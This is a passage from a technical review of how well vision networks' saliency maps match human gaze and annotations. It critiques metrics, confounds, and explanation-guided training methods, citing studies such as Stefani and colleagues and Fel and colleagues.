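Stefani and colleagues matched the explanation method to the architecture. They compared three networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and Vision Mamba, which reads image patches as a sequence and carries information along in a running state. For ResNet-50 they used Grad-CAM and two related methods that don't need gradients. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score drops when that map is switched off, and Score-CAM weights each map by the class score when that map is used to mask the image. For ViT-Base and Vision Mamba they used versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, ViTLRP and MambaLRP.

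Their human references came from three eye-tracking datasets, each with its own task:

- For photographs of 200 bird species, 25 people without training in ornithology compared two similar species and then had three seconds to classify a picture of one of them.
- For 1,083 chest X-rays, a single radiologist read each image. The classes were normal, pneumonia and congestive heart failure.
- For faces, 20 people freely viewed 120 portraits for three seconds each, without being asked to name the emotion. The networks, by contrast, learned to classify seven emotions.

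Let P be the model's map and Q the gaze map, both rescaled to sum to one, and let M = (P + Q)/2. The similarity measures are

Jensen–Shannon similarity = 1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Chi-square similarity = 1 − Σ (P − Q)²/(P + Q)

and the Pearson correlation between the values of P and Q over all pixels. The sums also run over pixels. The Jensen–Shannon measure runs from 0 to 1 and the other two from −1 to 1, and identical maps score 1 on all three. The correlation ignores the overall level and contrast of a map and measures only whether it is high and low in the same places. MambaLRP also produces negative values, which mark evidence against the predicted class, and Stefani and colleagues set these to zero because gaze has no equivalent.

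These are the main results on the test images. "Frozen ViT" is a second version of ViT-Base in which only the final layer and the class token were trained.

| Images | Model and method | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 84.5% | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | ViT, ViTLRP | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Frozen ViT, ViTLRP | 83.7% | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
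| Birds | Mamba, MambaLRP | 84.3% | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| X-rays | ViT, ViTLRP | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Frozen ViT, ViTLRP | 73.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| X-rays | Mamba, MambaLRP | 63.6% | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
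| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 96.3% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | ViT, ViTLRP | 97.9% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Frozen ViT, ViTLRP | 70.2% | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Faces | Mamba, MambaLRP | 97.2% | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.11 |

On birds and faces, ResNet-50 agrees best with human gaze and Mamba worst. Stefani and colleagues conclude that built-in features of an architecture strongly affect its explanations, but their X-ray results show how much could come from the saliency method instead. For the same trained ResNet-50 on the same images, chi-square similarity ranges from 0.27 to 0.73 across three saliency methods. That range of 0.46 is more than twice the gap between ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM and ViT. By correlation, ResNet-50 is level with ViT when Grad-CAM is used and well ahead when Score-CAM is used. On birds and faces the three methods agreed much better, so the order of ResNet-50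 and ViT there doesn't depend on which one is used for ResNet-50. But ViT and Mamba were each tested with only one method, so it is unknown how much the choice of method affected their results.

### The Jensen–Shannon values

The published Jensen–Shannon values don't fit the published formula. For any two maps, the definitions above imply that

Jensen–Shannon similarity ≥ (1 + chi-square similarity)/2

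and the inequality also holds for averages over images. Mamba's chi-square similarity on X-rays is 0.8742, so its Jensen–Shannon similarity should be at least 0.937, but Stefani and colleagues report 0.8214. Of the 18 combinations of model, method and dataset in their test results, 16 fall below the minimum. The two exceptions are Mamba on birds and on faces.

All 18 values fit a different quantity, one minus the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. For Mamba on X-rays, this should be between about 0.79 and 0.82, while the printed formula would give about 0.95. The square root probably comes from a software default, because the Jensen–Shannon function in SciPy, a popular Python library, returns the square root of the divergence. Taking the square root does not change which of two maps is closer to the gaze on a given image, but it changes the size of the scores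 and the gaps between them. These values are therefore not comparable with values that other researchers compute from the printed formula.

### A flat map as a baseline

Mamba's X-ray scores are the highest in the table on two measures, but its correlation with gaze is essentially zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the map correctly shows where to look but not how strongly, but a map with no information about the image can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose an image has four regions and gaze of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2).

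| Map | Chi-square | Jensen–Shannon, as printed | One minus the square root | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | Undefined |
| Nearly uniform: (0.24, 0.26, 0.24, 0.26) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Focused: (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1 |

The focused map marks exactly the two regions that people looked at most, but it ranks far below the flat maps on both distribution measures. When gaze is spread widely, as it may be when a radiologist searches a whole X-ray, a map does better on these measures by being spread widely too. The overlap that Stefani and colleagues point to is also weak evidence, because a map with a small positive value everywhere overlaps with any gaze map.

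The published averages don't prove that Mamba's maps were flat, and Stefani and colleagues describe the Mamba maps they display for X-rays as extremely localised. Those maps are unlikely to be typical, because a map concentrated in a few spots could reach a chi-square similarity of 0.87 only if the gaze were concentrated in the same spots, and the correlation would then be clearly positive. Scoring a uniform map against the same gaze data would show how impressive 0.87 is.

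Mamba was also the least accurate model on X-rays, with 68 of the 107 test images correct, compared with 84 for ResNet-50 and 87 for ViT. Its maps may also be unstable, since its chi-square similarity was 0.73 on the training images and 0.87 on the test images, while the convolutional and transformer scores barely changed. Stefani and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in MambaLRP. If they are right, the difference reflects the saliency method more than the network.

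### Freezing the backbone

The two versions of ViT offer a cleaner comparison, because they share an architecture and a saliency method and start from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning could change every weight in one version, but only the class token and the final layer in the other.

On X-rays, freezing raised the Jensen–Shannon similarity from 0.48 to 0.65 and the chi-square similarity from 0.08 to 0.56, but it lowered the correlation with gaze from 0.16 to −0.04 and accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Stefani and colleagues conclude that freezing can give more meaningful explanations in medical imaging but reduces accuracy. The fall in correlation counts against their claim about explanations, because the two measures that improved reward a flat map and correlation does not. On birds and faces, freezing lowered all three measures.

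Stefani and colleagues also froze Mamba's backbone, because unfreezing parts of it brought no significant improvement. Comparing Mamba with the fully trained ViT therefore mixes the effects of architecture and training regime. The frozen ViT is the better match, and on X-rays both models have high distribution scores and no correlation. On birds, however, the frozen ViT has a correlation of 0.57 and Mamba only 0.13, so freezing does not fully explain Mamba's results.

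### Agreement between models

Stefani and colleagues also compared the models' maps with each other, using Grad-CAM for ResNet-50. In a separate test, they added up the predicted probabilities of pairs of models to see whether the pairs classify better together.

| Images | Pair | Correlation of maps | Accuracy of the better model | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 and ViT | 0.74 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
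| Birds | ResNet-50 and Mamba | 0.16 | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| Birds | ViT and Mamba | 0.16 | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| X-rays | ResNet-50 and ViT | 0.22 | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| X-rays | ResNet-50 and Mamba | −0.01 | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| X-rays | ViT and Mamba | 0.00 | 81.3% | 77.6% |
| Faces | ResNet-50 and ViT | 0.70 | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Faces | ResNet-50 and Mamba | −0.04 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Faces | ViT and Mamba | −0.03 | 97.9% | 99.2% |

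On X-rays, the maps from ResNet-50 and ViT have almost the same correlation with gaze, 0.15 and 0.16, but correlate at only 0.22 with each other. Because different maps can get similar scores, Stefani and colleagues are right to insist on measuring agreement with gaze separately from agreement between models.

They make a stronger claim about Mamba, whose maps resemble no other model's, proposing that it works by "a fundamentally different visual logic". The accuracies of the pairs give little support to this. Models that make different errors can correct each other, so combining two that reason differently should often improve accuracy. On faces, however, all three pairs reached about 99%, whether their maps agreed or not. On birds, the two pairs that include Mamba have equally dissimilar maps, but one gained about a percentage point and the other lost more than two. Adding a frozen ViT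 to the ordinary one helped on birds as much as adding Mamba did. These comparisons are rough, since the result of adding probabilities also depends on how confident each model is, but they show that dissimilar maps did not reliably go with complementary predictions.

### The trade-off between accuracy and alignment

In an older survey, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained models, which are trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to an image. They used the same gradient method to produce explanation maps for every network. Their main human reference was ClickMe, a game in which people mark the parts of a picture they think identify the object, so it captures relevance more directly than a bounding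 box. They measured the rank correlation between the network and human maps and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the human group. A score of 100% therefore means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached 38% alignment. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. A ConvNeXt model had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its alignment was 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which had 63% accuracy.

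Fel and colleagues included a control that the other surveys lack. They scored the average of all ClickMe maps as if it were a network's saliency map. This average is the same for every picture and reflects people's general tendency to mark the centre, where photographers usually put the object. Only 42 of the 84 networks had saliency maps that matched the regions people marked better than the average did.

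In ClickMe, players mark parts of an image so that a network, VGG16, can recognise the object. Players may have learned to mark the parts that help this older convolutional network, and this would favour similar networks in the survey. But Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with Clicktionary, a smaller set of 200 images from a version of the game with two human players.

They also ran a test that doesn't use saliency maps. They showed 199 people pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important features, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. They then showed the networks the same pictures and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more features appeared. More accurate networks were again less like people, which makes it unlikely that the trade-off is only an artefact of gradient maps. However, the two tests gave different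 results for individual models. BagNet33 came closest to people in this test, but its maps scored no better than ConvNeXt's.

As a remedy, Fel and colleagues proposed the neural harmonizer, which trains a network to produce human-like maps. At each training step, it computes the network's gradient map, shrinks this map and the ClickMe map to several sizes, standardises both, and keeps only the values above average. The loss is then

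L = classification loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ⁺ − Hᵢ⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

where Mᵢ⁺ and Hᵢ⁺ are the processed maps of the network and of people at size i, and the last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ. A vision transformer trained this way went from 28.7% to 72.6% alignment, and its accuracy rose by 4%.

The training rewards alignment directly, so its rise is unsurprising. In principle, a network could even achieve it by shifting all its logits together, as Srinivas and Fleuret described, without changing any prediction. The harmonized transformer also became more like people in the animal test, which is better evidence because that test was not part of the training. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the training recipe may account for part of the transformer's gain. Fel and colleagues checked that the recipe without the harmonizer matched published accuracies for ResNet50 and VGG16,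 but they do not mention this check for the transformer.

### Whether the trade-off still holds

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of TIMM models. They found that alignment with ClickMe rises with accuracy up to an adversarially trained Wide ResNet50, then falls steeply among more accurate models. They interpret the fall as a sign that the newer models have learned to use cues that people ignore, such as background textures.

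Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in the image, which tends to make its gradients smoother and its gradient maps cleaner. The peak may therefore partly reflect how well gradients describe the adversarially trained network there, rather than how much that network reasons like a person.

Linsley and colleagues also analysed which features of a model are associated with alignment. Training data and training method were significantly related to alignment below the peak, but not above it. This gives no support for attributing differences in alignment among the more accurate models to training or any other single design choice, though it doesn't prove that training has no effect there.

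The downward trend thus held in 2025 for models more accurate than those at the peak. The survey's most accurate models belong to the EVA family, whose EVA-02 dates from 2023, so the survey does not cover the vision systems of 2026. Most of the evidence also comes from one research group and its own human data. Stefani and colleagues found that ViT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on all three datasets but agreed less with gaze on birds and faces. This fits the trend, but could equally be due to the different saliency methods.

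### Isolating the effect of architecture

Map resolution is one of the easier confounds to remove. At the image size Stefani and colleagues used, ResNet-50's maps start as 14 by 14 grids and ViT's as 28 by 28 grids. Gaze maps are smooth, so fine detail in a model's map can only lower the correlation. Suppose a fine map equals a coarse one plus unrelated variation within each coarse cell, and the two parts have equal variance. The correlation with gaze then falls by a factor of √2, for example from 0.74 to 0.52. The gap between ResNet-50 and ViT on birds, 0.74 against 0.60, is smaller than that drop. Averaging every map down to the coarsest grid would show how much of the gap remains.

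Central bias calls for a different check. Stefani and colleagues observe that people looking at faces mostly fixate the nose and the area around the eyes, whereas ResNet-50's maps emphasise the mouth and cheeks. Yet the correlation between them is 0.68. Most of it may come from the fact that both are on the face and the face is in the middle of the picture. A researcher can estimate this share by pairing each saliency map with the gaze map of a different image:

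specific alignment = average similarity to the gaze on the same image − average similarity to the gaze on other images

A uniform map scores zero, and so does a fixed map of the centre, because neither changes with the image. The difference also cancels any advantage an architecture gains from generally broad or central maps. This measure may be too strict for portraits, where people look at nearly the same place every time and a model could reasonably rely on that place too.

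Adjustments of this kind cannot correct for a saliency method that is less faithful to one architecture than to another. Applying several methods to every model would at least show whether the ranking of the architectures depends on the method. Occlusion is a useful addition because it needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way for all three architectures, although they may react differently to the unnatural patch.

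The models also need the same training. Pretrained networks from a public library usually differ in training data, augmentation and loss as well as architecture, and each is a single training run, so chance adds further differences. A comparison can be confounded even when researchers build the models themselves. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found better alignment with convolutional image encoders than with transformer ones, but the two decoders it compared (the parts that produce text) differed in size as well as type.

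Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided the problem by keeping the architecture, size and data fixed. They trained eleven versions of a Wide ResNet that differed only in α, which sets the balance between classifying images (α = 0) and modelling what images look like (α = 1). Agreement with ClickMe was highest at α = 0.3 and lower at both extremes, so changing the training goal was enough to change alignment within one architecture. Part of the change may come from the maps themselves, because Srinivas and Fleuret had found that bringing a classifier's implicit model of images closer to real images makes its gradient maps look more like the objects. But the networks' behaviour also changed. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, versions with a higher α more often classified it by shape.

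## Experiments that change one part of training

Chang Ortega and colleagues changed only the training goal of a single architecture. Experiments of this kind avoid several problems of surveys. All versions have saliency maps of the same resolution. A saliency method that suits some architectures better than others cannot favour any version, because they all share one architecture. If the versions also start from the same pretrained weights, they share much of the chance variation between runs.

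The models being compared can still differ by chance because of any training they do not share. Further training can itself change the saliency maps, so a comparison with an untouched model does not separate the effect of a particular change from that of longer training. The change may also affect how well the saliency method describes the model, for instance by making its output smoother, even if the model still relies on the same features.

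### Fine-tuning on human fixations

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used a control for the effect of further training. He fine-tuned the transformer ViT-B/16 on maps of where people looked in 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The maps come from SALICON, a dataset that approximates eye fixations with mouse data. Only the attention layers, about a third of the weights, could change. The loss was

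L = D(z, z₀) + KL(M, H)

where z is the final class token of the model being tuned, z₀ is the original model's class token for the same photograph, and D is their mean squared difference. M is the model's attention map, H is the human map, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Knights computed M by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token.

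The control went through the same training, except that each photograph came with the fixation map of a different photograph. On 5,000 new photographs, the properly trained version's maps were closer to the human maps than the control's or the original model's were, on all five similarity measures. Knights also checked three known tendencies of human gaze.

| | People | Original model | Shuffled fixations | Matched fixations |
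|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to animate minus inanimate objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Attention to small minus large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Spread of the map (entropy, in bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The first two rows compare attention per unit of area. In the third row, a uniform map would have log₂(224 × 224) = 15.61 bits, so all the model maps are still fairly close to uniform.

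Shuffled fixation maps are as smooth and as concentrated near the centre as matched ones, so neither these properties nor the further training can explain why the matched version did better than the shuffled one. These factors do explain part of the matched version's improvement over the original model. The shuffled version made about half of the matched version's gain in attention to animate objects and about 40% of its shift towards small objects. Each version was trained only once, and the significance tests compare only photographs, so they can't account for variation between training runs.

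The control does not test whether the classifier now relies more on the regions people look at. The first term of the loss keeps the class token close to its original value, and Knights froze the classifier, which takes only that token as input. A model that satisfied both terms perfectly would have human-like maps and the same predictions as before. Knights found strong evidence of equal accuracy. On ImageNet, the results were 222 times as probable if the tuned and original models were equally accurate as if they were not. The corresponding figures were 243 for distorted images and 89 for ObjectNet, which varies viewpoint and background. He concludes that the alignment did not reduce accuracy, but the same results would follow if training had changed little except the maps. Rollout uses only the attention weights, not the content that each patch passes on, so a patch can receive more attention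 without having more effect on the prediction.

Knights considers the objection that the model merely absorbed the shape of human maps. He replies that the loss had no term for animals or object size, and that the original preference for large objects reversed. But absorbing the shape of human maps could also cause this reversal. A blend of three parts original map and one part human map would already show a preference for small objects, because 0.75 × (−0.007) + 0.25 × 0.030 ≈ 0.002.

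A similar procedure with ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM lowered the correlation with human maps from 0.39 to 0.11 and ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that transformers are better suited to this training because their attention layers are separate. But he also changed the type of map, the learning rate and the weight of the map term, which fell from 1 to 0.01. The loss was meant to raise agreement with people, so the training may simply have failed.

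### Guidance from masks

Explanation-guided training adds a term to the loss that rewards maps for matching a mask, or penalises saliency in the wrong place. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a penalty. For each image they minimised

L = −log p(correct class) + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

where A_d is 1 if a person has marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, pₖ is the probability of class k, and the last term is the usual penalty on large weights. Because the penalty uses log-probabilities, a network cannot satisfy it by adding the same function to every logit.

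The first test used 5-by-5-pixel images that a network could classify by checking either whether the four corners had the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. With ordinary training, the network consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising gradients in the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. The same architecture can therefore learn to solve a task from different regions of the image, and a term in the loss can determine which regions it uses.

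The Decoy MNIST test provides evidence that does not depend on explanation maps. Each digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade matches the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images. When training penalized gradients in the square, accuracy matched the 96% that the same architecture reaches on normal MNIST, which shows that the network had stopped depending on the square.

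The same method fails when the cue is on the object. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) compared several methods on Decoy MNIST and Colored MNIST. In Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the colours are reversed for the test.

| | Decoy MNIST | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8% | 0.1% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 99.0% | 0.1% |
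| Attention guidance of Yang and colleagues | 96.2% | 64.9% |

A penalty on the background cannot discourage a network from using the digit's own colour. Yang and colleagues instead trained the network's maps to match masks that a vision-language model produced from the prompt "digit". For the coloured digits, they reduced each mask to a thin band along the digit's edge. Guidance about location can evidently help with a colour cue if the mask is narrow enough to favour shape, but the network still misclassified about a third of the test images.

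Human masks are expensive, so later work has tried to learn them. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) alternately trained a classifier and a second network, the masker. The masker is trained to select a small, smooth region so that the classifier gives the correct class a high probability when only that region is visible and a low probability when it is hidden. The classifier then learns to label the images while matching its Grad-CAM maps to these masks. A match therefore shows agreement with the masker rather than with people, and the masker may mark the background if the background helps the classifier.

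The experiments used photographs of five kinds of object from four collections. When models were trained on one collection and tested on another, the new method was more accurate than ordinary training in 8 of 12 combinations, and average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.9%. The experiments also varied the masks and tested models on the collection used for training.

| Masks used for guidance | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
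|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| General segmentation model | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Learned by the masker | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

Masks from the segmentation model lowered accuracy on all four collections, although Hong and colleagues write that guidance from fixed masks improves performance. Masks that only recorded brightness did better than the segmentation masks on all four, and on VOC2007 they did as well as the learned ones. A gain in accuracy after explanation-guided training is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to use the regions in the masks. The extra term may help for other reasons, such as reducing overfitting.

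### Adversarial training and readable gradients

Adversarially trained networks, which learn to withstand small misleading changes to an image, tend to have gradient maps in which the object is easy to recognise. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) takes such maps as a sign that robust networks capture "relatively higher level visual concepts". But the maps could also become clearer without any change in the evidence the network uses.

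Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a geometric explanation. For a linear classifier with score w·x and two classes, the distance from an image x to the nearest point where the label changes is

ρ = |w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. So a linear classifier is hard to mislead exactly to the extent that its gradient resembles the image. To test this on deep networks, they fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on gradients, which also makes networks more robust. The more robust networks had gradients that resembled the images more closely on average, but within any one network the resemblance showed no visible relation to how robust the network was on a particular image. Their measure uses no human reference, and a gradient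 that reproduced the whole picture, background included, would get the highest possible value.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses a dataset called BlockMNIST to show that a network's gradients can highlight parts of an image that the network doesn't rely on. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the label, and the other always contains the same pattern of lines. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks were both 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. If the digit were the human reference, the two kinds of network would differ greatly in explanation alignment even though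 neither relies on the pattern.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which a gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only that block. They also proved that training a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset can lead to gradients of equal size in every block where the signal might appear.

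A small calculation shows how different the maps can be. Let t be the evidence for a 1 over a 0 in the top block, and b the same for the bottom block. An image with a 1 on top has (t, b) = (1, 0). One model computes t + b and another computes t|t| + b|b|, and both label the image "1" when the result is positive. They give the same label for every pair of values. But at (1, 0) their gradients are (1, 1) and (2, 0), so IoU with the digit's block is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. The maps reflect a difference in how the outputs respond to small changes, since raising b from 0 to 0.1 moves the first output by 0.1 and the second by only 0.01.

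Robust training seems to produce this kind of difference in real networks. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, divide a gradient into a part along the directions in which natural images vary and a part perpendicular to them. Reducing the perpendicular part does not lower accuracy on natural images, but reducing the other part can remove information that the classifier needs. Moderate robust training therefore mostly removes sensitivity to changes that natural images do not contain. In 18-layer networks trained on small photographs, increasing the robustness penalty at first made the gradients more like those of a separate generative model of images. Beyond a certain point, both this similarity and accuracy fell.

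They also tested behaviour by adding a letter "A", unrelated to the label, to MNIST images and then adding noise to either the letter or the digit. The ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the adversarially trained one. In this sense, adversarially trained networks depend relatively less on irrelevant regions, and their clearer maps at least partly reflect a difference in behaviour.

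But neither the letter nor the pattern of lines helps to predict the label. Srinivas and colleagues point out that when the background is correlated with the class, it is part of the signal, and even the best possible classifier may have large gradients there. So we shouldn't expect robust training alone to stop a network from using the railway tracks in photographs of locomotives. Checking whether it has stopped would require testing it on photographs of locomotives without tracks.

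### The loss of the final classifier

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, changed an even smaller part of the model. They froze pretrained networks and trained only a new final layer on top, using one of two losses. Cross-entropy does not change when all the logits shift together. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σₖ [tₖ log σ(fₖ) + (1 − tₖ) log(1 − σ(fₖ))]

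where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, fₖ is the logit of class k, and σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Raising all the logits together now increases the loss for the wrong classes.

Each map covers a grid of photographs of different classes, and its score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. The results are for layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50 networks. CLIP learned from images with captions, and the other three from images without labels.

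| Pretraining | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

The choice of loss for the last layer affected the maps more than the choice of pretraining did, but it had little effect on accuracy. For three vision transformers tested in the same way, accuracy changed by −0.4, +0.4 and −1.2 percentage points.

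The effect depends on the saliency method and on the test. Grad-CAM showed no consistent improvement on ordinary networks. With one method designed for transformers, the grid scores rose by 4 to 16 points, but the share of attribution inside ImageNet's bounding boxes rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. A likely reason is that anything added to every class's logit highlights all the objects in a grid, but in a photograph of one object it may fall mostly on that object anyway. Scores based on bounding boxes may therefore be less sensitive to this choice than grid scores are.

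Two models can have different explanation maps without reasoning differently. Gairola and colleagues constructed two final layers that give identical probabilities for every image, but their maps had grid scores of 65.7% and 11.9%. Both models use the image in the same way to choose a label, so this gap does not reflect a difference in reasoning. Layers trained separately with the two losses are harder to judge. They receive the same features from the frozen network but can weight them differently, and they may make different predictions even if their accuracy is similar. Some of the difference between their maps may therefore reflect real differences in what they rely on. Gairola and colleagues also found that predictions after binary cross-entropy training were usually more stable when they deleted the pixels with the least attribution. This could be because the maps are better or because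 the classifier is less sensitive to missing pixels. Explaining the difference between two logits would show how much of the gap between maps comes from the choice of which output to explain.

### Alignment as a training target

If a model was not trained for alignment, a high alignment score is some evidence that it relies on the object, because a model that relied on the background would be less likely to score highly. Training for alignment weakens this evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of models that rely on the object score highly, as do 20% of models that rely on the background. If both kinds are equally common, a high score raises the probability that a model relies on the object from 50% to 80%. If alignment training raises the shares that score highly to 95% and 90%, a high score raises that probability only to about 51%.

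The second share could rise because training can change saliency maps without changing much else. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained on MNIST with an added loss term that keeps the maps stable when the image changes slightly. The maps became more stable and clearer, with little effect on accuracy.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves, for gradients, occlusion and two other methods, that if two models have identical explanations for every possible input, their predictions are identical up to a constant. Alignment training does not meet this condition in practice, because it only brings explanation maps closer to a target on the training images, often after rescaling.

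Using alignment to choose between models weakens the evidence in the same way. Yang and colleagues selected their training settings by multiplying validation accuracy by one minus the attention loss. A good alignment score for the selected model is then partly a result of the selection, even on new images. Scoring the model with another saliency method is a better check, but the two methods may share weaknesses.

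Changes in behaviour provide more independent evidence. Ross and colleagues randomised the grey squares, and Yang and colleagues reversed the colours. Fel and colleagues' animal test of their harmonized network served the same purpose. Tests on a new collection of photographs, like those of Hong and colleagues, are also useful, but they do not isolate the cause, because accuracy can improve for reasons unrelated to the masks.

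The strength of the alignment term should be chosen without using the altered images. This is difficult when the validation images contain the same spurious cue as the training images, because relying on the cue then raises validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁, the weight on the explanation penalty, until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal in size. This method doesn't need images that lack the cue.

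Researchers should run the same behavioural test on a control model trained with the wrong masks. In the fixation experiment, they would hide regions that people rarely look at and compare how much the predictions change in the models trained with matched and shuffled masks. If the matched model relies more on the regions people look at, its predictions should change less, and this difference should recur across several training runs.

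## Tests that alter the input

When two models' maps differ, a researcher can change the regions where they differ and compare how the models' outputs respond. This directly tests whether each model relies on those regions. It requires no planted cue or retraining, so it also works on existing models.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion are the standard tests of a saliency map against a model's behaviour. Deletion starts with the original image and replaces its pixels with black, grey or a blurred copy, the most salient first. Insertion starts with a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. If p₀, p₁, …, p_T are the probabilities of the original class over T steps, the area under the curve is

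AUC = (1/2T) Σₜ (pₜ + pₜ₊₁), with t from 0 to T − 1

A faithful map gives a low AUC for deletion, because the probability falls early, and a high AUC for insertion. Neither test uses a human reference.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied both tests to a network that recognises hand signs. Deleting pixels in the order of the Grad-CAM map gave an AUC of 0.081, against 0.211 for a random order. Inserting pixels gave 0.888 in the Grad-CAM order and 0.605 in a random order. A related method, Grad-CAM++, produced sharper maps that fitted tightly around the fingers, but they were less faithful. When the network was given only the region that Grad-CAM++ marked, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average. The sharper maps might well have scored higher in a comparison with a human mask of the fingers.

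Removing parts of the input in random order is an important control when comparing models, because some models lose confidence faster than others no matter which parts are removed. *EvalAttAI* (2023) therefore normalises deletion and insertion scores with a random baseline.

When two models' maps differ, a researcher can test each map on both models to check whether the models rely on different parts of the input. The deletion scores below are invented.

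| | A's map on A | B's map on A | A's map on B | B's map on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models rely on different regions | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both regions matter to both models | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The method gives a poor map for B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The gap in explanation alignment between the two maps could be the same in all three cases, but only the first case supports the claim that the models rely on different regions.

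### Minimal sufficient explanations

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) used altered images to compare 13 ImageNet networks. All but the older VGG19 had between 19 and 28 million parameters. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024.

They divided each image I into 7 by 7 patches and looked for small sets of patches that were enough for a confident prediction. Let f(N) be the probability of the predicted class when the network sees only the patches in N and a blurred copy of everything else. N is a minimal sufficient explanation if

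f(N) ≥ 0.9 f(I), and f(n) < 0.9 f(I) for every smaller set n inside N

An image can have several such sets. Jiang and colleagues looked for them with beam search, which builds combinations of patches step by step and keeps only the most promising.

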